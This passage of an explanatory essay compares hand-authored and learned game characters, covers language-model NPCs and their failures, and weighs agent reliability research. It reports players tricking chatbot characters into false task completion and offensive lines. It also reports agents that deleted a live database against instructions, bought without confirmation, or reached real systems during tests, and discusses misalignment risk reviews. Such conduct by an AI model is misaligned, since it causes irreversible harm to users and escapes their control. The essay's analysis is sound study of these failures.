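2. **How much work is a change?** To move from the smallest version of the game to the largest, the author had to describe 8 more events and 29 more interventions. Chen and colleagues estimate that the equivalent script would have needed hundreds of edits.
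3. **How varied are the results?** A manager that always forced the same good story would score poorly. The tree that best matched this one produced more than 6,000 different stories in 50,000 simulated runs.

The comparison may overstate the drama manager's advantage, because a person could probably write a shorter script than a program would infer from examples. But the trees sometimes chose forbidden interventions, so a correct script would need extra conditions. Chen and colleagues also counted nodes and descriptions, not hours of work. *Using Expressive Language Generation to Increase Authorial Leverage* measured time and found that expert writers produced variations of dialogue faster by editing generated lines than by starting from scratch.

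Applying the idea to a learned character would require a different comparison. EA's goalkeeper takes in 110 numbers and continuously adjusts where it moves and how fast. A tree that copied it closely could be enormous, but nobody would need to write that tree to get a good goalkeeper. A better test would give the same list of designers' requests to two teams, one working on a hand-written character and the other on a learned one. Researchers would record how many hours each change took, whether it worked and what else it broke. Players would then rate both characters without knowing which was which.

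Suppose (the numbers are invented) that both versions of a stealth guard end up equally good. The hand-written guard takes 100 hours to build and 4 hours per change. The learned guard takes 400 hours to set up, but only 1 hour of people's time per change. After n changes, they have cost

100 + 4n and 400 + n hours,

which are equal when n = 100. But if every change also needs a night of training, and the team makes one change at a time, it takes 100 nights to get there. A studio with two months left before release would do better with the hand-written guard, while one that keeps its characters for several sequels might prefer the learned one.

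### A slow exchange

In 2002, the developer Paul Tozour predicted that research and game development would grow closer (Straeubig, 2019, *Games, AI, and Systems*). But in 2015, one game AI developer told *Game Developer* that he mostly used techniques that were already well known in the 1970s.

Some research does reach games, often late. In 80 Level's *Game AI Expert Explains Where AI Actually Belongs in Game Development*, Luke Dicken, who led AI research at the publisher Zynga, traces the director in *Left 4 Dead* (2008) to a method the University of Iowa published in 1994 for a driving instruction system. He thinks many useful algorithms are "languishing in research papers".

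The walking methods in *ARC Raiders* came from robotics, and Singh-Blom explained them to other developers in *Learning to Move*, a talk at the Game Developers Conference in March 2026. Roboticists have also adopted behavior trees from games.

### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Researchers often blame the industry's caution when studios ignore their work. Jacob Schrum, who helped build the BotPrize winner UT^2, complained to Game Developer that studios take "almost no note" of cutting-edge AI research, although many of its techniques can produce amazing results. In the same article, the game AI consultant Dave Mark said that when a designer likes a trained character but wants it to do one thing slightly more often, developers retrain it and "hope for the best", whereas with most hand-written systems they adjust one or two settings and restart.

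How long retraining takes and whether it works have changed since 2015. EA can correct a specific fault in an afternoon, though the fix may weaken the character elsewhere. This is strong evidence that learned characters can be adjusted, but the process is too slow for a designer who wants to try twenty settings in a morning.

Whether studios are too cautious depends partly on how often risky experiments fail. Embark kept five to ten people on its walking robots for years and almost dropped the system several times because it didn't look good enough. The project eventually succeeded, but developers usually give interviews about successful games rather than abandoned experiments, so it's hard to know how many similar projects failed. A small studio might not survive even one failure.

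Other disagreements would remain even if training were instant and free. Eladhari, Sullivan and colleagues argue in *AI-Based Game Design* that new kinds of games need AI at their center, with the game and the AI shaping each other. They accept "smoke and mirrors" in some games, but think an illusion of intelligence breaks down when players can explore it closely. They also say that completely predictable systems feel mechanical and "dead". A studio making a conventional stealth game could accept all this and still want a guard that gives up after thirty seconds, because it isn't trying to make a new kind of game.

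Eladhari and colleagues did have to solve one problem that studios would recognize. In their game *Prom Week*, players influence the relationships between high-school students, whose behavior depends on complicated social rules. At first, the game showed too little of the characters' reasons for players to follow what was happening. The team then added too much explanation, and finally cut it down to what players wanted to know, such as whether Zack wants to date Lil.

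## Characters driven by language models

Players of *Prom Week* choose from a list of actions, but a character driven by a language model can respond to whatever the player says. The model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. A game can use that text as a line of dialogue, a choice of action or a statement about what is true in its world. Nobody writes the replies in advance, so designers have to influence them indirectly.

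### From a question to a reply

Suppose a player walks up to the guard in the stealth game and says, "I'm the new cook. Let me in." The game first builds a prompt, the text from which the model generates its reply.

The prompt starts with a persona. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, a guide for people who build *Fortnite* levels, divides a persona into personality and knowledge. The guard's personality might be that he is tired and proud of his job, and never uses more than ten words in a reply. His knowledge might be that the gate leads to the kitchen and that cooks carry passes. Epic recommends short descriptions, sample lines and some repetition of essential facts. The model usually follows such instructions, but the guard may occasionally use fifteen words. To enforce the limit, ordinary code must count the words and reject longer replies.

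The game then adds lore and memories. One example is PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that the studio Krafton tested in the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds* in June 2026. It is well documented because NVIDIA (2026) interviewed two of its developers. Ally can look up weapons and rules in a dictionary that Krafton curated. It also keeps a record of each player's name, favorite weapons and earlier matches. Epic's characters, by contrast, lose their memory after every round.

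The model also needs information about what is happening now. Ally has observation tools, small functions that read the game's data and return it as plain text, such as "You are armed with M416, 24/30 bullets in the magazine." For the guard, a tool might return "It is two in the morning. The visitor has no pass."

The model then generates a reply, and a separate program turns it into speech. If the character can also act, the model picks from a list of actions the game recognizes, such as staying put, opening the gate or raising the alarm. In Ally's case, a behavior tree carries out the choice.

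| Part | What the designer controls | What is only likely |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The text of the prompt | The character stays in character |
| Lore and memory | What the game stores and when it supplies it | The reply uses it without adding to it |
| Game state | Which facts the game supplies | The reply agrees with them |
| Speech | The voice, and which replies the game blocks | The words |
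| Actions | The list, and the conditions for each action | A sensible choice at the right moment |

Some of the uncertainty arises because the program usually picks at random among several likely continuations. But removing the randomness wouldn't make the guard predictable. In 80 Level, Dicken points out that two wordings of the same sum are very different questions to a language model, so a guard who turns away "the new cook" might admit "the new chef".

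Dicken also warns that the companies providing these models often adjust them, so a character that passed its tests may later behave differently. A studio can avoid this by controlling the model that its characters use. Krafton runs Ally's model on the player's computer, though mainly to avoid delays. Epic now hosts its own models, according to its *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*.

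### Words, actions and facts

Wording is the safest thing to leave to a model. Ordinary code makes the guard give up his search after thirty seconds, and the model only generates what he mutters as he leaves. The line may be rude or too modern for the setting, or it may mislead the player, for instance if the guard says he'll search the roof and then walks back to his post. But the patrol still works, and the game can play a recorded line whenever a check rejects the generated one.

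Letting the model choose the guard's actions is riskier. He can perform every action on the list, but he may do so at the wrong time. A fleeing player could shout that the captain has called off the search, and the guard might go home after two seconds. The limits on chase length that constrained the hungry guard would work here too, leaving the model control over only ten seconds of the chase.

The greatest risk comes from letting the model decide what is true in the game. A player might falsely claim to have shown the guard a pass. If the model accepts the claim and the game acts on it, the gate opens and the quest to find a pass becomes pointless. The guard can also mention things that don't exist, such as a spare key under the fountain. The game then either creates the key, letting a chance remark change the level, or leaves the player to search for nothing.

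Invented facts also last longer than bad lines, because the game feeds earlier replies back into the prompt. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each reply has a 1 percent chance of containing a made-up fact. After 50 replies, the chance that the guard's record contains at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

This ranking is about damage to the game. For a studio's reputation, wording alone can be the biggest danger.

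### Offensive lines from Darth Vader and Ryza

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a conversational Darth Vader to *Fortnite*. Players could recruit him to their team and ask him about the Force or for strategy advice, according to Epic's *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model and ElevenLabs' voice software produced his replies. He spoke in the voice of the late James Earl Jones, with the permission of Jones's family.

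Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that Darth Vader swore that same morning, after a player cursed at him. Epic told a reporter that it had changed the game within 30 minutes of the incident, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* gives the time of the announcement as 11:19 a.m. Eastern.

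In another clip, Vader appeared to say an anti-gay slur. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes Epic as saying that he was replying to a prompt about "carcinogens" and that the company had fixed this too. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a legal complaint about the use of AI for his voice.

Even a repair as fast as half an hour may be too slow. If Vader gave a million replies in that time and one in 100,000 was offensive, players would have heard ten offensive replies, and a single recording is enough for a news story. A filter that caught 90 percent of them would still have let one through. Players were also trying to provoke him, which makes offensive replies much more common than in ordinary conversation.

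SpiralAI faced a similar problem in August 2026 with *RyzaChat*, a Japanese chat game about the heroine of the *Atelier Ryza* games. Players wrote messages that made her give explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies. Automaton's *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (28 August 2026) reports that the company pointed to its terms of service and threatened to involve the authorities in serious cases. SpiralAI blamed the players, whereas Epic had treated Vader's lines as a fault in the character. A warning may discourage some people, but it doesn't change what the character can say.

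In April 2026, Epic opened the technology to *Fortnite* level builders for testing and planned a full launch for 30 July. 3DM's *《堡垒之夜》开始为NPC加入AI语音 即将推出对话功能* (2026) reports that 36 existing characters received voices and personas, and that Epic had fixed 17 of the personas. Level builders can write other personas, so Epic can't check every character the way it could check Vader. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) therefore bans characters designed to give medical advice or act as romantic partners, and builders who break the rules can lose their accounts. Parents decide whether their children can talk to the characters. Players can report a reply, which sends Epic a text log of the conversation.

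### Imaginary deeds in *Where Winds Meet*

*Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game set in tenth-century China, came out worldwide in November 2025. Players can type or say anything to some of its characters. According to All Things How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners*, each of these conversations has a hidden condition for success, and a hint above the chat window suggests what it is. One lonely guard, Zhao Dali, believes he'll never find a wife, and the player has to convince him he has a chance. Characters the player has befriended send weekly gifts, such as an item that raises a skill by one point.

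Players soon found other uses for the AI chatbot characters in *Where Winds Meet*. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* describes a player who convinces one of these characters that he got the player's character pregnant. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) reports that another player shared a mildly erotic scene with the site.

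PCGamesN reports that players could skip the work a character had asked for by repeating the end of whatever the character said back as a question. When asked to find a buried treasure chest, a player would reply "The buried treasure chest?" and carry on like this until the character thanked them and ended the conversation. It's unclear why this worked.

The other trick is easier to understand: the characters describe their own actions in brackets, so players did the same and typed that they had completed the task. The model had no reliable way to distinguish an event in the game from a claim in the chat. This matters less for Zhao, whose condition depends on what he believes, since a comforting lie may cheer him up as well as the truth would. But ordinary code could have checked whether someone had found a treasure chest, because that is a fact about the game.

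The system also failed in the opposite direction. Some characters answered every goodbye with another goodbye, so the conversation never ended and the player got no reward.

The studio, Everstone, seems to have been in no hurry to respond. Where Winds Meet's *Hearts Unite as the Winds Meet* (2025), a progress report from nine days after release, lists fixes to connections, translations and menus but none to the chat characters. It gives only examples, so there may have been other fixes, but Kotaku was still describing the echo trick in December. Everstone could wait because these characters had little effect on the rest of the game. GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* notes that they don't replace the main characters or affect the game's lore, and their gifts are small.

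### Teammates that take orders

Ubisoft and Krafton have given language models some influence over what characters do. In Ubisoft's experiment *Teammates*, the player enters an enemy base with two companions, Pablo and Sofia, who follow spoken orders. At first only the companions have weapons, so the player has to tell them where to hide, whom to attack and when. A voice assistant called Jaspar can also point out enemies, explain the story and change the game's settings.

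By November 2025, Ubisoft had shown the game to a few hundred players in a closed test (Ubisoft, 2025). The company says that players in early experiments quickly connected with the characters, and that it is using the testers' feedback to refine the system. It doesn't mention any misuse, but this is its own account, and pranksters have a much smaller audience in a closed test than in *Fortnite*.

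Krafton's Ally reached the public on 17 June 2026, in a test that ran for about two weeks. Its language model shares control with a behavior tree, although Krafton's head of AI described Ally as "reasoning, acting autonomously", much as Bethesda had once promoted Radiant AI. The behavior tree handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat on every update of the game, while the model works out what the player wants, coordinates with them and generates speech. At 60 frames a second, a reply that takes one second would arrive 60 frames late, which is tolerable in a conversation but not in a gunfight. Krafton's developers say they spent much of their effort deciding how to divide tasks between the model and the behavior tree.

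They also restricted Ally to one map and one mode. A fixed list specifies which items it can use, which it can only recognize and which don't exist there. Its model has 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which makes it small enough to run on the same graphics card as the game. Players valued the quick responses, and Krafton decided that speed mattered more than broad reasoning. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026), however, is unenthusiastic about Ally.

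### Keeping the facts in ordinary code

A conventional program can record what is true in the game and let the model change only a few things. The programmer Bicking built the text adventure *Intra* this way because he wanted the code to track whether the player was holding a key and whether a door was locked.

*Intra* first rewrites whatever the player types as speech or an attempted action. If the player types "Marta and Ama get into a disagreement", the game records that the player attempts to provoke one. The game then uses a second prompt, which includes a dice roll, to have the model judge whether the attempt is possible, how hard it is and what would follow. The model can describe the outcome freely but can change the recorded state only in ways the author allows. In the first room, for example, it can unlock one particular door.

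The same method would have blocked the bracket trick in *Where Winds Meet*. The model would rewrite "(Hands over the treasure)" as an attempt to hand over the treasure, and the program would find that the player didn't have any. The model's rewriting is reliable only most of the time, so the real protection is the program's check of the player's belongings.

Bicking also gives each character only the events it could have witnessed. This is more dependable than telling a character to keep a secret. For example, nobody can trick a guard into revealing a password that never appeared in his prompt, though he may invent a wrong one.

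Ally's developers use a weaker version of this approach. They trained its model to check the game's data again before stating a fact, rather than rely on what it read earlier. The data is correct when Ally reads it, but training doesn't guarantee that it will check every time.

Designers can also write the goals of a conversation and leave the wording to the language model. The company Convai sells tools for this. Its *How Narrative Design Works* describes conversations made up of sections, each with an objective for the character and a set of decisions that can follow from the player's answers. This keeps the story on routes the designer laid out, although software still has to determine which decision an answer matches.

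Where that judgment has consequences, the designer can add a condition that talking can't satisfy. In an example from Epic, a player who wants to enter a tournament must reach a certain level and also persuade a character that they are worthy. The rule might be

gate opens = (level ≥ 20) and (character persuaded).

The model outputs whether the character is persuaded, while the game tracks the player's level. The gate will stay shut for a player at level 3, whatever they say.

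Epic has added filters on top of its models to check wording, and the characters direct players who mention self-harm to professional help. But the "carcinogens" episode suggests that filtering by words alone is hard, since a reply that is harmless in conversation can sound like a slur in a short clip.

### Testing replies that nobody wrote

Epic Games' *Using the Prompt Editor Tool in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes how to test a character without starting the game. The designer can chat with it by text or generate many responses at once. Clicking a reply shows which prompt triggered it and which earlier messages influenced it. In Epic's example, a restaurant cashier talks about perfecting their craft in the kitchen. The designer corrects this by adding that the cashier only works the register and specifying who does the cooking.

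This helps with debugging, but it explains less than a decision log does. Even if "proud of his job" influenced the guard's refusal, the designer has to run the test again to find out what the guard will say without those words.

Clean test results can also be misleading. A guard who breaks character in one conversation out of 100 has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 test conversations without a mistake. If players then have a million conversations with him, he'll break character about 10,000 times. Polite testers will also miss the failures that players find by trying to make him break character.

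Krafton first used automatic checks to test whether Ally used its tools properly and whether its words matched its actions. It then compared versions of Ally in tests with real players. According to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, the company rented whole internet cafes, where more than 1,000 people played about 40,000 matches.

Krafton tried to predict which version players would prefer by adding up weighted scores for dialogue and action. The testers' rankings were very different from the predictions, so the company kept adjusting the weights to match what players cared about. This supports the weaker claim that nobody can write the formula for a good character before seeing how the character behaves.

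Few comparable measurements come from outside the studios. Without a shared benchmark, researchers can't yet say how much more often one kind of character stays in role than another, or how much players care.

### What a script can't supply

The best argument for these characters is that they can respond to things no writer anticipated. Suppose a scripted conversation offers five choices at each of six steps and never reuses a reply. It then needs

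5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ + 5⁵ + 5⁶ = 19,530 replies,

nearly four times the number of combat lines that Bungie listed for *Halo*. It still wouldn't have an answer for a player who claims to be the guard's long-lost cousin.

Many players enjoy this freedom. De Meo, in *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, praises the hilarious conversations it leads to, and Gamepressure found that the system works surprisingly well, even though mentioning AI in a game usually angers players. Much of the fun comes from the same looseness that lets players cheat. Bicking hopes players will solve problems in valid ways that no one else has found, which would be a more lasting pleasure than making a guard say something silly.

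Memory adds to the appeal. One player asked Ally to look out for a rifle called the Beryl, and in later matches Ally started finding it without being asked. A conventional program could also store a favorite weapon, but the player would probably have to choose it from a menu instead of mentioning it in conversation.

Writers can keep a role. Virginie Mosser, the narrative director of *Teammates*, still writes the story and the characters' personalities, but she sets "fences" within which the characters improvise instead of writing fixed lines. *AI Use in Game Design* (Zeng, 2026) lists inconsistent characters and less control over the story's structure among the problems that can arise when the fences are weak.

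Dicken's more basic objection starts from the designer Sid Meier's definition of a game as a series of interesting choices. He argues that a language model adds choices without making them interesting. A player who has to talk their way past a hotel receptionist has endless things to try, and Dicken expects this to become frustrating. As a designer, Bicking had the related problem of not knowing what it would mean to be good at such a game.

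The objection is strongest when players must get through a conversation to reach something else they want, such as an open gate. They will look for a phrase that works and use it every time. The objection is weaker when players want the conversation itself, as with Zhao, whom they can console in many ways. The stealth guard is mostly an obstacle, so a model could usefully vary what he mutters and perhaps let the player bluff him once, while ordinary code enforces the thirty-second rule and controls the gate's lock.

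## Does the case for authored behavior apply to capable agents?

Ordinary code can control the guard's gate because the designer knows in advance when it should open. But someone who asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a large program usually doesn't know which files the agent will have to change. Such an agent is a language model working in a loop. It chooses an action, such as reading a file or filling in a form, gets the result, and chooses again until the task is finished.

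The five premises behind authored characters come from game development, so each needs checking again before it can apply to an agent that writes software or runs errands. Researchers who study working agents tend to compare them with things other than game characters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares them with aircraft and nuclear reactors.

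### Wanted for results

The premise that a character should provide an experience rather than win does not hold for most working agents. A guard who misses on purpose can improve a stealth game, but users don't want a bookkeeping agent to make deliberate arithmetic errors. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, in tasks that would take people weeks. The user wants the finished program, so a lifelike manner adds little, and a convincing but inaccurate explanation can lead the user to approve a bad change.

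For the most part, it is still hard to write the aim down as a score. Software is a partial exception because automatic tests can check it. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes coding as a good use for agents partly for this reason. But it also calls human review crucial, because code that passes its tests may not suit the wider system. For example, an agent told to make a web page load faster could pass a speed test by removing the pictures.

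Errands are harder to score. If a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, an agent that minimizes the fare may save 15 euros by choosing a flight that lands at three in the morning. The user could add a penalty for night arrivals, but has dozens of such preferences and will think of some only after seeing the booking.

Even professionals make mistakes when they write such tasks. In τ-bench, a widely used test, agents handle simulated customer-service requests. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks removed, the agents' accuracy rose significantly, and their confidence matched their results better because the wrong answer keys had made some correct agents look overconfident.

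### Trials with real costs

Game developers refine a character by testing and adjusting it repeatedly, and if a merchant dies during a test, the tester can reload. Outside a game, an agent's mistake may be permanent. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

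A high success rate doesn't make up for mistakes like these. Suppose an agent saves $20 per task but deletes a $500,000 database once in every 10,000 tasks. It succeeds 99.99 percent of the time and still loses an average of $30 per task. A thousand trial runs would have a 90 percent chance of missing the problem.

Developers still rely on trial and adjustment, but they have to do more of it where mistakes are harmless. Anthropic recommends extensive testing in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from real systems. This separation can fail. After agents gained access to real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic blamed both weak operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

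### What happens when an agent repeats a task

To adjust an agent's behavior, designers must be able to foresee the effects of a change or check them quickly and thoroughly. This applies at least as much to an agent with access to a bank account as to a guard in a game. It is less clear that the last premise is right about how hard it is to foresee and explain the behavior of agents driven by language models.

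Rabanser and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

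(2p − 1)².

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A stricter measure, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses, is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. Two imaginary agents with the same average show why these measures are useful:

| | Average success | Five successes out of five | Outcome consistency |
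|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A always solves the same nine tasks out of ten | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Agent B solves each task nine times out of ten | 90% | 59% | 0.64 |

A user can learn which task Agent A can't do, much as a player learns that a guard never checks the roof, but Agent B's failures follow no pattern that a user could learn.

The real agents had low outcome consistency, including those with the newest models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order.

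Agents had more trouble with reworded instructions than with broken tools. Most coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when a request changed from something like "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". This makes agents harder to tune, because the instruction is the main control most users have. If two phrases with the same meaning produce different results, users can't easily predict what a deliberate edit will do. The newest models handled rewording modestly better.

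Some agents are steadier in practice. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the screens and menus in cars. The agent ran six tests five times each, and 25 of the 30 results matched the usual result for their test. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error. An error is less serious than a false "OK" because a developer can see it and run the test again.

Training can also make agents more consistent. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports that agents varied significantly less after training that rewarded consistency, but also notes that an agent can be consistently wrong. If an unattended agent fails the same way every time, that consistency helps only if someone notices and stops giving it the tasks it fails.

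Watching an agent repeat one task may also reveal little about how it will approach another. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) analyzed about 9,000 attempts at software tasks. Agents using Llama models behaved somewhat alike when they repeated a task, with consistency scores of 0.31 to 0.35, but scored below 0.09 across different tasks. Agents using Claude and GPT-4o scored above 0.76 across tasks. I give the size of this gap little weight because the models are old, the Llama agents all ran inside the same surrounding software, and a simpler measure of the same behavior didn't separate the two groups.

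### Knowing when an agent will fail

An agent that can't be fully consistent could still warn its user. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task, and checked the answers for calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds in 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

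Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but a well-calibrated agent can still give no useful warning. If it succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and reports 80 percent confidence every time, the user can't tell which 20 to check. Discrimination, the ability to separate likely successes from likely failures, generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't noticeably improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

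It is harder still to show that an agent won't do something rare and terrible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting against their developers' intentions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

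The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it tests an argument rather than the models. Anthropic could have blocked the review but made no redactions. The company lists among its limitations that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their behavior may change suddenly as they grow. Either would make past tests a worse guide to future behavior. If limited ability is the main reason for confidence, the case for safety also weakens as the models improve.

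Logs and replay help developers find out what an agent did, and automatic tests can check some of its work quickly. The last premise is therefore too strong about checking, at least for software. It holds up better for explanations and the effects of small changes. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. Developers have since released stronger models, so current figures may be better.

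### Unpredictable moves, predictable victory

The analogy is weakest on whether the designer or the agent knows more. A game designer knows where the guard, the player and the key are, and can move any of them. The guard has no useful information that the designer lacks, so scripting its behavior wastes none.

People use capable agents to find things they wouldn't find themselves, such as the cause of a fault or a shorter proof. A user who insisted on predicting every step would lose much of that advantage.

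Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with chess. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the idea after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about minds greater than his own. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves when they built a program that played better than they did. But they knew it would try to win, and could be more confident about the result than about its next move.

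A capable agent's unpredictability differs from ordinary randomness. Suppose you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You can predict the two programs' next moves equally well, but you should expect RandomBlue to play much worse. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

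*Halo*'s enemies have nearly the opposite design, with predictable reactions and unpredictable fights. Arbital doesn't discuss game characters, but the contrast shows that "predictable" is too vague a requirement for agents. A player needs to foresee an Elite's reactions in order to plan. But someone who wants an agent to fix a bug may not care which file it reads first, as long as it fixes the bug and doesn't damage anything else.

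Chess makes this kind of trust unusually easy, though, because checkmate is an exact goal and a move can't have side effects outside the board. An agent that skillfully pursues a badly worded request may predictably achieve something the user didn't want. Skill doesn't guarantee the outcome either, as KataGo's defeats by amateurs show. The agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests were inconsistent in whether they succeeded, not only in how, so their failures can't be explained as superior moves that people don't understand.

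The programmers did know that every move Deep Blue made would be legal. Similarly, a spending limit or read-only access to a database rules out certain actions without anyone having to predict which of the remaining ones an agent will choose.

### The case against built-in knowledge

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) challenges the case for writing an agent's behavior by hand. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". In chess, one of his examples, the methods that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.

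This suggests that hand-written instructions for how an agent should find a software fault may help this year's model but hold back next year's. For example, a rule that the agent must read the error log first could waste time once a model can find the fault from the code.

Sutton's explanation also suggests why the lesson applies less to games. He says researchers build in human knowledge because they treat the available computation as fixed, although far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Computation is nearly fixed for a game studio, because its characters have to run on consoles that players already own. A company using an agent can switch to a better model when one comes out, so it has more reason to avoid instructions that will soon be obsolete.

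But the lesson is about what makes AI effective, not what people should allow it to do. A better model may not need know-how such as "Read the error log first," but a limit such as "Don't delete customer records without approval" still applies to it. The limit may even become more important, because a more capable agent can find more ways to reach and delete the records.

### Fixed workflows and free agents

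Developers of working systems also choose between scripts and autonomy. Anthropic's 2024 guide distinguishes workflows, in which ordinary code sets the order of steps, from agents, in which the language model directs its own process. The guide doesn't mention games, but a workflow is much like an authored character with generated dialogue.

When a customer asks for a refund, a workflow uses a model to sort the message into a category, code to look up the order and check it against the refund policy, and a model to draft the reply. A free agent gets access to the order system and the policy, and an instruction to resolve the problem. The agent might detect that the customer has paid twice, which the workflow would miss if nobody had written a step for it, but the agent might also refund the wrong order.

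Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest design that works. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. An agent should get real information from its surroundings after each step, pause for human feedback at certain points, and stop after a set number of attempts.

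The choice between a workflow and an agent depends partly on how much mistakes cost. Given 1,000 refund requests, a workflow might handle 800 with an error rate of 0.5 percent and pass 200 to people, while an agent might handle all 1,000 with an error rate of 5 percent. The workflow makes 4 mistakes and the agent makes 50, but the agent saves people from handling 200 requests. If people make no mistakes, the agent is the better choice only when a mistake costs less than about 4.3 times as much as having a person handle a request.

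Developers can also change the agent's surroundings, as game designers do. Anthropic's coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the folder the agent is in. The developers changed the tool to require each file's full path, and the mistakes stopped. They spent more time improving the agent's tools than its overall instructions.

Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, puts more emphasis on agents' ability to adapt and recover from errors. The two designs can also work together, as when Riot Games' tester Buddy turned a successful free run into a script. This works when a task recurs in much the same form, but a script that fixed one software fault may be useless for the next.

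### A hundred steps

A common argument for short workflows is that small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chances of getting through 10 steps and 100 steps without an error are

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To get through 100 steps 90 percent of the time, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.9 percent of them.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that one error ruins the task, and that the agent never recovers. Changing these assumptions makes a large difference:

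| What happens to errors | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| They are independent, and the agent never recovers | 37% |
| They are independent, and the agent repairs nine out of ten | 90% |
| They all occur in the same 1 percent of tasks | 99% |

An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again is closer to the second row than the first. An agent that has misunderstood the request may get every step wrong, which is closer to the third row. Results can also be worse than the simple formula predicts, because an unnoticed early error can cause mistakes in later steps. Anthropic warns about such compounding errors in its 2024 guide.

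Cutting an agent's task from 100 steps to 10 doesn't necessarily make it more reliable, because people or ordinary code must still do the work of the other 90, and they can fail too. Checks are most valuable just before a step that is hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment. They matter less when the agent can try again, as when it rewrites a faulty function.

How reliable an agent must be therefore depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a person could review the work first. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Predictable failures would make the reviewer's job much easier. A reviewer would have to check everything Agent B did,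 but could take over the one task in ten that Agent A always fails.
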